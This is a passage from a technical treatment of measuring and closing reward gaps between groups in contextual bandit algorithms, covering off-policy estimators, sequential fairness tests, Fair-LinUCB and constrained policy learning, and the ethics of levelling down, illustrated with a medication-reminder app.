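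Another approach, the direct method, trains a model to predict rewards and averages its predictions. This can hide a gap between groups. A model that does not include group as an input might predict the same success rate for message 1 in both groups, 0.64, which is the message's average over all patients. The estimated gap would then be zero instead of the true 0.30.

The doubly robust estimator combines both approaches. In the form given by Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, and applied to one group, it is

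V̂(g, π) = (1/n(g)) × Σ { r̂(xₜ, π) + [π(aₜ | xₜ) / eₜ(aₜ)] × [Yₜ − r̂(xₜ, aₜ)] },

where r̂(x, a) is the model's prediction and r̂(x, π) is its average over the arms that π would choose. The estimator starts from the prediction and corrects it whenever the log contains a relevant result.

Suppose the model predicts 0.64 for message 1 in group B, where the true rate is 0.4. A round with message 2 contributes 0.64. With message 1, a success contributes 0.64 + 10 × 0.36 = 4.24, and a failure contributes 0.64 − 10 × 0.64 = −5.76. The expected contribution is

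0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × (0.4 × 4.24 − 0.6 × 5.76) = 0.40,

so the correction removes the model's error completely. If the choice probabilities are exact, this works with any prediction based only on earlier data. If they are estimates, the result is still unbiased as long as the reward model is accurate, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust.

Both weighted methods are much safer if the system records the choice probabilities as it makes each choice, which Dudík and colleagues call "perfect logging". A Thompson sampling algorithm changes these probabilities after every reward, so reconstructing them later would require its exact state in every round. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* studies prescription reminders that a pharmacy system sent as soon as each medicine was ready, and treats this as a stand-in for random timing. If medicines for male patients tended to be ready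 at different times of day for reasons that also affected pickup, the estimated gap could be wrong.

UCB rules cause a more basic problem because they pick one arm with certainty. Every other arm has probability zero, so weighting cannot make up for its missing results.

### Rarely tried arms

Large weights make an estimate noisy. The table shows approximate standard errors for the value of message 1 to group B, based on 200 reminders with a constant choice probability.

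| Chance of message 1 | Expected tries | Inverse-propensity weighting | Doubly robust, accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.139 | 0.110 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.446 | 0.346 |

A good prediction helps only a little, because the variance still grows in proportion to 1/e. When e is 1%, the standard error is larger than the true difference of 0.2 between the two messages.

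A bandit algorithm creates this problem as it learns. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021) simulate Thompson sampling with five types of people, each with a different best treatment. One type makes up 60% of arrivals and the others 10% each. They estimate what would happen if everyone received the treatment that is best for the majority. As the algorithm learns, it rarely gives this treatment to the four small groups, so the data contain little evidence of how badly the treatment would work for them. After 1,000 observations, the direct method's estimates are far too low on average, while the doubly robust estimates are unbiased but sometimes very far from the true value.

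The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Hadad and colleagues explain why this assumption fails. In some runs an arm does well early and gets many tries, so its estimate is precise, while in others it starts badly and gets few tries, so its estimate is very noisy. Across all runs, extreme errors are therefore more common than under a bell curve.

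Their solution gives less weight to rounds in which the arm was unlikely to be chosen. They average the doubly robust scores with weights hₜ, the simplest version of which is

hₜ = √(eₜ / T).

Under ordinary inverse-propensity weighting, a success collected at a probability of 0.01 counts 50 times as much as one collected at 0.5. With the additional weights, it counts about seven times as much. Each round then contributes about equally to the variance, whatever happens during the run. As the data grow, the distribution of the errors approaches a bell curve and the estimate's small bias disappears.

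This works only if choice probabilities don't fall too fast. Hadad and colleagues require them to stay above a constant times t^(−α) for some α below 1, so the algorithm must explore more than one that minimizes regret. Their simulations used three arms and a floor of (1/3) × t^(−0.7). The weighted intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even for an arm tried only about 50 times in 100,000 rounds. Ordinary intervals around arm averages contained it much too rarely when the arms were equal or nearly so. But the plain average often had the smaller typical error, so it may be the better single estimate.

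A floor for the whole population may be too low for a small group. Over 100,000 rounds, the floor in these simulations guarantees about 35 tries of an arm, and only about seven of those would go to a group with 20% of arrivals. Reliable estimates for both groups require a floor based on each group's own number of rounds.

### When ordinary standard errors are enough

Researchers have recently studied which algorithms produce data that auditors can analyse without such weights. The main condition, called stability, comes from a 1982 paper by Lai and Wei. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines an algorithm as stable if the number of times it tries each arm keeps growing and gets ever closer, in percentage terms, to a value that is the same in every run. The errors in each arm's average then approach a bell curve, and ordinary confidence intervals become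 valid.

The Pólya's urn process from the previous section isn't stable in this sense, because its shares settle at different values in each run.

Stability is especially useful for UCB rules because their logs don't allow inverse-propensity weighting. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) reports that researchers have established stability for a broad class of these rules, and *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) reports that LinUCB is stable too. An auditor could therefore use the ordinary averages from a stable UCB algorithm after a long enough run.

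But stability requires more exploration. Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, prove that no stable algorithm can achieve the best possible regret rate of order √T. Their stable algorithms have regret higher by a power of log T. This extra regret falls on the people the system serves, so an operator who makes the system easier to audit also has to decide which group will bear it.

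*Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) shows that a weaker form of stability is enough to estimate a single quantity, such as the reward gap between two groups under a fixed policy, even if the data on other quantities are too thin or irregular to estimate them. But all of these results apply to long runs, and a group with 20% of arrivals takes five times as long as the whole population to supply the same amount of data.

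### What one run of the health app can show

After 1,000 reminders, the group-aware app has expected averages of 0.69 for the 800 reminders to group A and 0.56 for the 200 to group B. The rough standard error of the gap is

√(0.69 × 0.31 / 800 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 200) ≈ 0.039.

If the observed gap is 0.13, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.21. Group B accounts for 82% of the variance, so unlimited data on group A would reduce the standard error only to 0.035.

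The expected gap of 0.13 consists of a 0.10 difference in attainable reward and 0.03 due to learning. Even an auditor who knew the attainable difference could not detect the remaining 0.03 in one run, because it is smaller than one standard error. Detection gets harder as the run continues, because the part due to learning shrinks faster than the standard error. After 10,000 reminders, the standard error has fallen to 0.012 and the part due to learning to 0.0045.

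Counting the wrong messages works better. The loss per reminder in a group is the share of wrong messages multiplied by the difference between the messages' success rates. The log gives the share of each message, so the only uncertainty is which message is better and by how much. With ordinary averages as the estimated success rates, the standard error of the learning effect is about 0.018 after 1,000 reminders, when the effect is still unclear (1.7 standard errors), and 0.002 after 10,000, when it is just visible (2.3 standard errors). The average for a message the algorithm rarely sends also tends to be too low, which exaggerates the difference between the messages and the loss.

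### Checking the gap while the algorithm runs

An auditor who tests for a gap every week and stops at the first significant result will eventually raise a false alarm, even if each test has only a 5% error rate. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) repeated a standard test on each new batch of credit and census data without correcting for the repetition, and the false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded one half.

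They propose a test based on an imaginary gambler, who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the groups differ. In each step, the gambler sees one result from each group, and the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ × (result for A − result for B).

The stake λ may depend on earlier results but not on the current ones. If λ is 0.2, wealth grows by 20% when only the member of group A succeeds, falls by 20% when only the member of group B does, and otherwise stays the same. If the groups have equal expected results, the gambler can't expect to gain, whatever the stakes. The probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the auditor can check after every step and report a gap as soon as wealth reaches 20.

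Chugg and colleagues compare a model's predictions for the two groups. Their method can be adapted to observed rewards because the bets are fair as long as both groups' expected rewards are equal at each step. If success rates stayed at 0.69 and 0.56, a gambler using the best constant stake would need about 170 pairs to reach a wealth of 20 at the average rate of growth. Group B accounts for one reminder in five, so that would take about 850 arrivals.

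Most auditors would allow some gap. To test whether it exceeds a tolerance ε, the gambler subtracts ε from the difference at each step. To test in both directions, the gambler splits the money between two games, one of which must reach 40 times its starting amount. The expected waiting time grows roughly as 1/(gap − ε)². With a tolerance of 0.10 and a constant gap of 0.13, the test on the health app would need about 3,800 pairs, or 19,000 arrivals, and the learning effect would have disappeared long before then.

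This test also differs from the cumulative mean in that it checks whether the groups' expected results are equal in every step. In the app that takes turns, the test would very probably raise an alarm during the first half, although the cumulative gap ends at zero.

A betting test can reveal a gap, but the lack of an alarm doesn't show that a system is fair. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a test with three possible outcomes: compliance, violation or too little evidence. The test compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance and a gap below it, and stops when one fits much better. In experiments on fixed classifiers, the test was often still undecided about systems with a gap close to the tolerance when the auditor's budget ran out. Giving the auditor the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes greatly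 reduced the number of queries, but helped little in these close cases. Unlike the betting test, this test uses stopping limits that don't exactly guarantee its error rate.

Confidence sequences are more informative because they give a range for the value itself at every point in time. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true value, however often the auditor looks. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) constructs them from inverse-propensity and doubly robust scores, including for algorithms that are still learning. An operator could use one for each group to check a new policy before introducing it. The method needs known choice probabilities that are above zero for every arm the new policy might choose, which rules out UCB logs. It also assumes that earlier choices and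 rewards don't affect who arrives or how they respond, which would be false if badly served patients deleted the app.

One of their examples shows why each group needs its own range. In a trial, most people have a 1/5 chance of receiving a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a 1/1,000 chance. Most results for the new treatment have a weight of 5, so the trial may estimate the treatment's average value for the whole population quite well. In the high-risk group, every such result has a weight of 1,000, and there may be none.

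### Repeated runs, simulations and a random share

A standard error from one run doesn't measure how differently the algorithm might behave in another run. In the app that picks its message style by a single coin toss, a long run gives a precise estimate of a gap of about 0.2, although the average gap over many runs would be zero. For the patients in that run, the gap of 0.2 is what matters, but someone deciding whether to use the same algorithm elsewhere also needs to know how gaps vary between runs.

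A company could start separate copies of the health app in several regions. Averaging the gaps from seven runs of 1,000 reminders each would lower the standard error from 0.039 to about 0.015, so a learning effect of 0.03 would be two standard errors. But every copy has to learn from scratch, so the seven copies would lose about 112 doses, compared with 24 for a single app in its first 10,000 reminders.

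Simulated runs harm nobody, and a thousand of them would reduce the standard error to about 0.001. The true success rates are known in a simulation, so each group's losses can be counted exactly. However, the results depend on how accurate the assumed rates are. Rates taken from the app's own log may understate how well a rarely sent message works, so it makes sense to repeat the simulation with higher rates for such messages.

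The most direct remedy is to choose the message at random for some of the reminders. As Nie and colleagues note, data collected without regard to earlier results give unbiased averages. Suppose the app chooses between the two messages with equal probability for 10% of its 10,000 reminders. About 200 of these go to group B, or 100 per message. The estimated difference between the messages in that group then has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with a true difference of 0.2. After only 1,000 reminders, group B would have just ten random results per message, and the standard error would be 0.22.

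The coin tosses also make the rest of the log more useful. Even if a UCB rule chooses all the other messages, each possible message has at least a 5% chance of being sent, so no result gets a weight above 20.

Half of the patients in this random share get the wrong message, so over 10,000 reminders the app loses about 100 doses, 80 in group A and 20 in group B. Randomising 200 reminders in each group instead would reduce the loss to 40 doses, but it would raise the standard error of the difference between the groups' success rates with message 1 from 0.054 to 0.067. Each group would then lose 20 doses, and because group B has only a quarter as many reminders as group A, it would lose four times as many doses per reminder.

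## Algorithms that close the reward gap, and what closing it costs

An operator can try to close a reward gap by changing how the algorithm chooses arms. This may raise the worse-off group's reward, but it may instead only lower the better-off group's, and sometimes both groups end up with less than before.

### How Fair-LinUCB works

Huang and colleagues designed Fair-LinUCB to equalise two groups' cumulative mean rewards. LinUCB scores each arm by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and Fair-LinUCB adds a third term for fairness.

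To calculate this term, the algorithm keeps a running mean of each group's rewards, both overall and for each arm. The group difference of arm a is

Δ(a) = group A's mean reward from arm a − group B's mean reward from arm a.

Whether this difference counts for or against the arm depends on which group is ahead overall:

F(a) = −Δ(a) if group A is ahead, and F(a) = Δ(a) if group B is ahead.

F is therefore positive for arms that have worked better for the group that is behind. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so F lies between −1 and 1. The algorithm picks the arm with the highest value of

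predicted reward + α × width(a) + (γ/2) × α × (smallest width) × (1 + F(a)).

Here width(a) is the square-root term from LinUCB, which shrinks as data on the arm accumulate, and the smallest width is the minimum over all arms for the person who has just arrived. The parameter γ controls how much fairness counts, and at γ = 0 the algorithm is LinUCB.

In the health app, group A is ahead. The group difference is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for message 1 and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for message 2, so F is −0.3 for message 1 and 0.1 for message 2. The fairness term therefore favours message 2, which is the better message for group B but the worse one for group A. The widths can vary with the person's features, but F is the same for everyone, so the algorithm can't favour message 2 for group B alone.

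F also doesn't depend on the size of the overall gap, so a lead of 0.001 changes the scores as much as a lead of 0.1. If every arm gives group A the same advantage, for instance because its members are better educated, the fairness term is equal for all arms and doesn't affect the choice.

### The regret bound and the long-run gap

The standard analysis of LinUCB bounds the loss in each round by 2α × the chosen arm's width. The fairness term can add at most γα × the smallest width, so Huang and colleagues bound the loss by (2 + γ)α × the chosen arm's width. Over T rounds with d features, both algorithms have a regret bound of order d√T log T, but Fair-LinUCB's is (2 + γ)/2 times as large, or 2.5 times at γ = 3.

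In Huang and colleagues' proof, the difference between their regret bound and LinUCB's keeps growing with the number of rounds, T. They nevertheless describe their bound as worse "only up to an additive constant", and repeat the phrase in the 2021 version, although an additive constant would stay fixed however long the algorithm runs. The extra regret is still moderate, because regret per round shrinks towards zero for both algorithms.

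Fair-LinUCB can't always close the reward gap. As both groups' regret per round approaches zero, the gap approaches the difference in the reward they can attain, which is 0.10 in the health app. Removing that difference would lose group A 0.1 doses per reminder. Group A makes up 80% of arrivals, so the average loss over all reminders would be 0.08 doses. Over T reminders the loss would total 0.08T, which eventually exceeds any bound of order √T log T, so no algorithm can keep this gap closed and also keep its regret within such a bound. Huang and colleagues write that Fair-LinUCB can "guarantee there is no reward gap between different subgroups", but they prove a bound only for regret.

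The correction fades because the fairness term in the score becomes too small to outweigh the loss in doses. Once group A has received message 1 about 100 times, the smallest width for its members is about 0.1. With α = 0.5 and γ = 3, the fairness term then favours message 2 by only 0.03, while message 2 yields 0.2 fewer doses per reminder than message 1 for group A.

### The simulated video recommendations

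Huang and colleagues found no suitable public data, so they built a simulation from two datasets. The simulated students are people from the Adult dataset, which records income, education and work, and the arms are 100 YouTube videos, 30 with a male speaker and 70 with a female speaker. The reward includes 0.3 when the student and speaker have the same gender.

The algorithms first served 3,000 students, half of them male, and then 2,000 more while continuing to learn. The paper plots average rewards from both phases, but its tables cover only the last 2,000 students. The gaps in the tables therefore leave out the first 3,000, who together lost the most reward to exploration, although cumulative mean reward is supposed to include them.

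Under LinUCB, women received an average reward of 0.839 and men 0.802. Fair-LinUCB with γ = 3 brought both to 0.819. The table gives the reward gap and the average loss per student compared with the best video.

| γ | Average loss | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LinUCB) | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.000 |

Setting γ = 2 seems better than setting γ = 3, which Huang and colleagues call the best case because the gap disappears. The loss and gap at γ = 2 imply group averages of about 0.834 and 0.838, so men did much better than under LinUCB and women did about as well. Raising γ to 3 removed the last 0.004 of the gap but lowered both groups' averages by roughly 0.015 or more.

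Small differences like these may be due to chance, since the paper gives no margins of error. In the 2021 version, LinUCB's gap is 0.037 in one table and 0.029 in another, both without added noise.

Huang and colleagues also tried removing gender and every student feature strongly correlated with it, such as being married or being a husband. LinUCB's gap hardly changed, at 0.035. But the removed features don't include the indicator for a gender match between student and speaker. If a video has a female speaker and the indicator shows a match, the student must be female. The test shows that deleting obvious features may not be enough, but it doesn't show what a truly group-blind algorithm would do.

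The strongest results for Fair-LinUCB come from tests with random noise in the rewards. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, LinUCB's reward gap grew to 0.113, while Fair-LinUCB's was 0.025 with the same average loss. At a standard deviation of 0.3, both groups did better under Fair-LinUCB than under LinUCB, with men's reward rising from 0.777 to 0.810 and women's from 0.800 to 0.810. When an algorithm has learned badly for one group, pushing it towards arms that suit that group can correct the mistake.

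These results all depend on the assumption that matching helps men and women equally. A tutoring study summarised by the Overdeck Family Foundation found that female tutors raised girls' maths grades and their interest in science and technology, while boys did equally well with tutors of either gender. If videos worked the same way, girls' attainable reward in the simulation could be up to 0.3 higher than boys'. Closing that gap would mean withholding the most helpful videos from girls without benefiting boys.

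### When closing the gap hurts both groups

Which group is ahead depends on the supply of videos. Huang and colleagues varied it and kept γ at 3:

| Male / female speakers | LinUCB: men, women | Fair-LinUCB: men, women |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 0.824, 0.795 | 0.784, 0.783 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.824, 0.812 | 0.709, 0.709 |
| 30% / 70% | 0.802, 0.839 | 0.819, 0.819 |

When the supply of male and female speakers was balanced, women's reward was 0.012 lower than men's. Fair-LinUCB closed this gap by lowering both groups' rewards, women's by 0.103 and men's by 0.115, so women lost more than eight times the original gap. Both groups also lost reward when most speakers were male. The group that was behind gained only when most speakers were female.

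The fairness term could explain the large loss with balanced videos. When men are ahead by any amount, it favours videos with female speakers for everyone, so some men get a mismatched video. When women are ahead, it favours male speakers, so some women get a mismatched video. When the two groups are nearly equal, the algorithm can keep switching between these mistakes. Each mismatch adds 0.3 to the loss, so mismatches in a little over a third of rounds would account for all the additional loss.

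Tests of arrival order gave similar results. With 70% male speakers, LinUCB's gap was larger when it learned from all the men first. Fair-LinUCB closed the gap in either order but lowered the reward for both groups. When men came first, the reward fell from 0.834 to 0.789 for men and from 0.795 to 0.789 for women. When women came first, it fell from 0.822 to 0.802 for men and from 0.816 to 0.802 for women.

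Huang and colleagues note that a different γ might have reduced the losses when at least half of the speakers were male. They leave choosing γ to future work. An operator who watched only the reward gap would have no reason to change γ, because the gap is almost exactly zero in all these tests.

### Is levelling down ever justified?

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticises methods that make one group worse off merely to match another. It counts the better-off group's loss as levelling down if that loss was not necessary for the other group's gain.

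Closing the health app's gap by choosing group A's messages with a coin toss fails this test. Over 10,000 reminders, group A misses 800 doses, and group B gains none because it is already at its best rate of 0.6.

If the app has been sending everyone message 1, the success rates are 0.7 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Switching only group B to message 2 raises its rate to 0.6 and leaves group A at 0.7. Moving both groups to 0.6 looks like a reasonable trade from this starting point, since group A loses 0.1 and group B gains 0.2, but group B's gain doesn't depend on group A's loss.

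Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why methods for fixed datasets often level down. These methods usually look for the most accurate classifier that treats the groups equally. Changing the least certain decisions in both groups, so that the rate of positive decisions rises in one and falls in the other, achieves equality with the least loss of accuracy. They saw this when they ran examples from two common software toolkits. Reports usually give only the difference between the groups, so readers can't tell who was made worse off.

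Strict egalitarians think equality is good in itself, even if nobody benefits. Most egalitarians also care about how well people do. Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider practical reasons for levelling down, such as removing an unfair advantage when people compete for something scarce. A college that spends heavily on men's sports may be unable to give women's teams the same budget, so dividing the money fairly requires spending less on the men's teams.

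The other is to put pressure on whoever could fix the inequality. When opponents sued to stop same-sex couples from marrying, Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the question. Its purpose was to extend marriage to everyone. Similarly, a developer might hold back a model's performance for the largest group of customers until the company improves it for the others.

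This argument has some force in the health app. Under an equality rule, the operator would have a strong reason to look for a message that works for 70% of group B, because finding one would also restore group A's 800 doses. But group A's patients didn't cause the problem, and the missed doses may harm them. A deadline or a fine would put pressure on the operator without giving patients a worse message.

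Levelling down can also express contempt for the group that asked for equality. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, leaving Black and white residents equally without public pools. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

### Limiting the gap when learning from past records

A company can also apply a fairness constraint before it introduces a new policy, by learning the policy from records of earlier choices. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* proposes a method for this. In the income test described earlier, learning without a constraint widened the gap between men and women from 0.003 to 0.165, although both groups gained.

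The gap widened in nine of ten comparisons of this kind, and both groups gained in all ten. But in the five that started from random choices, the gap had to start small. Each task was to pick the correct category for a person, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A random choice among k categories is right with probability 1/k whatever the person's group, so any policy that then learns faster or better for one group must widen the gap.

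The method maximises total reward on condition that the gap stays within a tolerance ε. It uses a policy gradient, which adjusts a neural network in small steps towards higher expected reward. After each step, it estimates both groups' rewards with a doubly robust estimator. If the gap exceeds ε, a penalty λ rises. If the gap is smaller, the penalty falls. The next step then weights the groups' rewards as follows:

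weight of the group ahead = 1 − λ, weight of the group behind = 1 + λ.

At λ = 0.3, for example, a reward counts as 0.7 in one group and 1.3 in the other. Unlike Fair-LinUCB, this method responds to the size of the gap and can learn different choices for the two groups.

If λ exceeded 1, the group ahead would have a negative weight, and the algorithm would gain by giving that group worse results. The paper warns that this would mean "explicitly harming one group's performance in order to achieve fairness". Its experiments cap λ at 0.5, so the weights stay between 0.5 and 1.5.

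The cap prevents deliberate harm but also limits how far the method can narrow the gap. In the health app, any policy that maximises a positively weighted sum of the groups' rewards sends each group its best message, so the gap stays at 0.10 even if the tolerance is 0.05. Positive weights can narrow a gap when the policy is still learning about the group with the lower reward, or when raising one group's reward lowers the other's.

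The paper compares its method with RobinHood, an earlier algorithm with a stronger guarantee. RobinHood lets users write their own definition of fairness and choose an acceptable probability of error. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) proves that the algorithm returns an unfair policy with at most that probability. To ensure this, RobinHood calculates a cautious upper limit on the gap and optimises reward only if this limit is within the tolerance.

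The table gives the average reward and the gap in tests based on randomly collected records, averaged over 30 runs.

| Test (tolerance) | No constraint | RobinHood | Constrained gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender (0.07) | 0.792, gap 0.165 | 0.757, gap 0.083 | 0.801, gap 0.061 |
| Income, by race (0.05) | 0.805, gap 0.084 | 0.775, gap 0.035 | 0.798, gap 0.058 |
| Drug use, by gender (0.03) | 0.470, gap 0.081 | 0.123, gap 0.018 | 0.489, gap 0.046 |
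| Drug use, by education (0.03) | 0.526, gap 0.086 | 0.137, gap 0.024 | 0.521, gap 0.033 |
| Exam grades, by parents' education (0.07) | 0.611, gap 0.138 | 0.507, gap 0.042 | 0.612, gap 0.049 |

The constrained gradient greatly reduced the gap with little or no loss of reward, but its average gap was still above the tolerance in six of the 15 main comparisons, which include two other ways of collecting the records. RobinHood's average gap was above the tolerance in five.

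RobinHood's conservative method greatly reduced its reward in the drug tests. It met the fairness requirement but was right only 12% to 14% of the time. Random guessing among the four categories would be right about 25% of the time, and its gaps of 0.021 by gender and 0.006 by education were also within the tolerance. With a looser tolerance of 0.05, RobinHood's reward rose to about 0.5. In the gender test, its reward was then higher than the constrained gradient's, 0.509 against 0.479, but its gap was also larger. RobinHood did better in Metevier and colleagues' own tests on tutoring, loans and criminal reoffending, where its rewards were competitive with those of other algorithms.

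In published comments, a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) objected to calling RobinHood's results fair when the guarantee concerns only a statistical property. The health app example supports this objection, because a policy with success rates of 0.6 in both groups satisfies an equality requirement with certainty, even though group A loses 800 doses with no benefit in return.

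The most practical test of the constrained gradient used more than 320,000 records of prescription reminders. The policy chose among 12 sending times:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Learned without a constraint | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Learned with the constraint | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Women did one percentage point worse under the constraint than under the unconstrained policy, and men did two points better. Both groups did better than in the past records. Here the company would have to choose between the two policies, since each is better for one group.

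To avoid policies that merely level down, the paper suggests training with several tolerances and discarding any policy if another does better for one group and no worse for the other. The operator then picks the remaining policy with the smallest gap. In the health app, the operator would choose 0.7 for group A and 0.6 for group B over 0.6 for both. A gap of 0.10 would remain because the available messages cannot help group B further.

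### Equality and three other aims

In the health app, equality is the only common aim that requires giving group A a worse message. The other aims come apart when the groups compete for something. Suppose the app already sends each group its best message, and a nurse can also phone 1,000 of the 10,000 patients due a reminder. A call raises the chance that the patient takes the dose by 0.25 in group A, but by only 0.10 in group B, whose members are often at work. The operator could share out the calls in several ways:

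| Aim | Calls to A / B | Group A | Group B | Doses taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1,000 / 0 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 7,050 |
| Equality | 0 / 1,000 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 6,500 |
| At least 0.62 in each group | 600 / 400 | 0.719 | 0.620 | 6,990 |
| Priority to the worse-off group | 0 / 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 6,900 |
| Each group within 0.02 of its own best | 400 / 600 | 0.713 | 0.630 | 6,960 |

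Group B reaches only 0.65 even with all the calls, so making the groups equal also requires sending the wrong message to a quarter of group A. Patients then take 300 fewer doses than if the nurse called nobody.

Equality is more attractive when one group's advantage harms the other. If applicants compete for a fixed number of places, better coaching for one group lowers the other's chances, so limiting that advantage helps the other group. Equality is also easy to check, because an auditor can compare two averages without knowing what either group could have achieved. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such comparisons as a warning sign but object to using them to decide which model to introduce.

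One proposal is to require a minimum level of performance in every group. An algorithm can't meet this requirement by treating the better-off group worse. A test on the Adult dataset raised women's rate of positive decisions to the men's level without changing the men's rate. This reduced overall accuracy more than the usual way of equalising the rates, which also lowered the men's rate. A smaller increase for women preserved more accuracy but left a gap between the two rates.

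A minimum makes most sense when people are seriously harmed below a known level, as when a drug works only if patients take most of their doses. Without such a level, the result depends heavily on the number chosen. A minimum of 0.60 would allow the nurse to call only group A, 0.65 would require every call to go to group B, and 0.70 could not be met. A minimum also gives no reason to help group B further once the group reaches it.

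Giving priority to the worse-off group doesn't require choosing a level. The strictest version, maximin, picks the policy under which the worst-off group does best. The argument for it is strongest when a benefit matters more to people who have less. It doesn't require levelling down, because lowering group A's success rate does nothing for group B. But it can give up a large benefit to one group for a small gain to the other. If a call raised a group B member's chance of taking a dose by only 0.01, maximin would still give group B all 1,000 calls, preventing 10 missed doses instead of 250. A milder version gives extra weight to the worse-off group. With the original numbers, the calls should go to group B only if a dose there counts more than 2.5 times as much as a dose in group A.

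Limits on group regret restrict how far each group can fall below its own best possible result, here the success rate it would have if it got all the calls. They address a harm that the other aims can allow, such as when both groups in a trial stay above a minimum while one takes nearly all the tests of a bad drug. Nash bargaining, described earlier, is another way to divide that burden.

But as in the earlier health app example, a group can have low regret because its options are poor. If a call helped group B by only 0.01, its best possible success rate would be 0.605. The group would be within 0.02 of that rate with no calls, so the operator could give every call to group A and still satisfy the limit for both groups.
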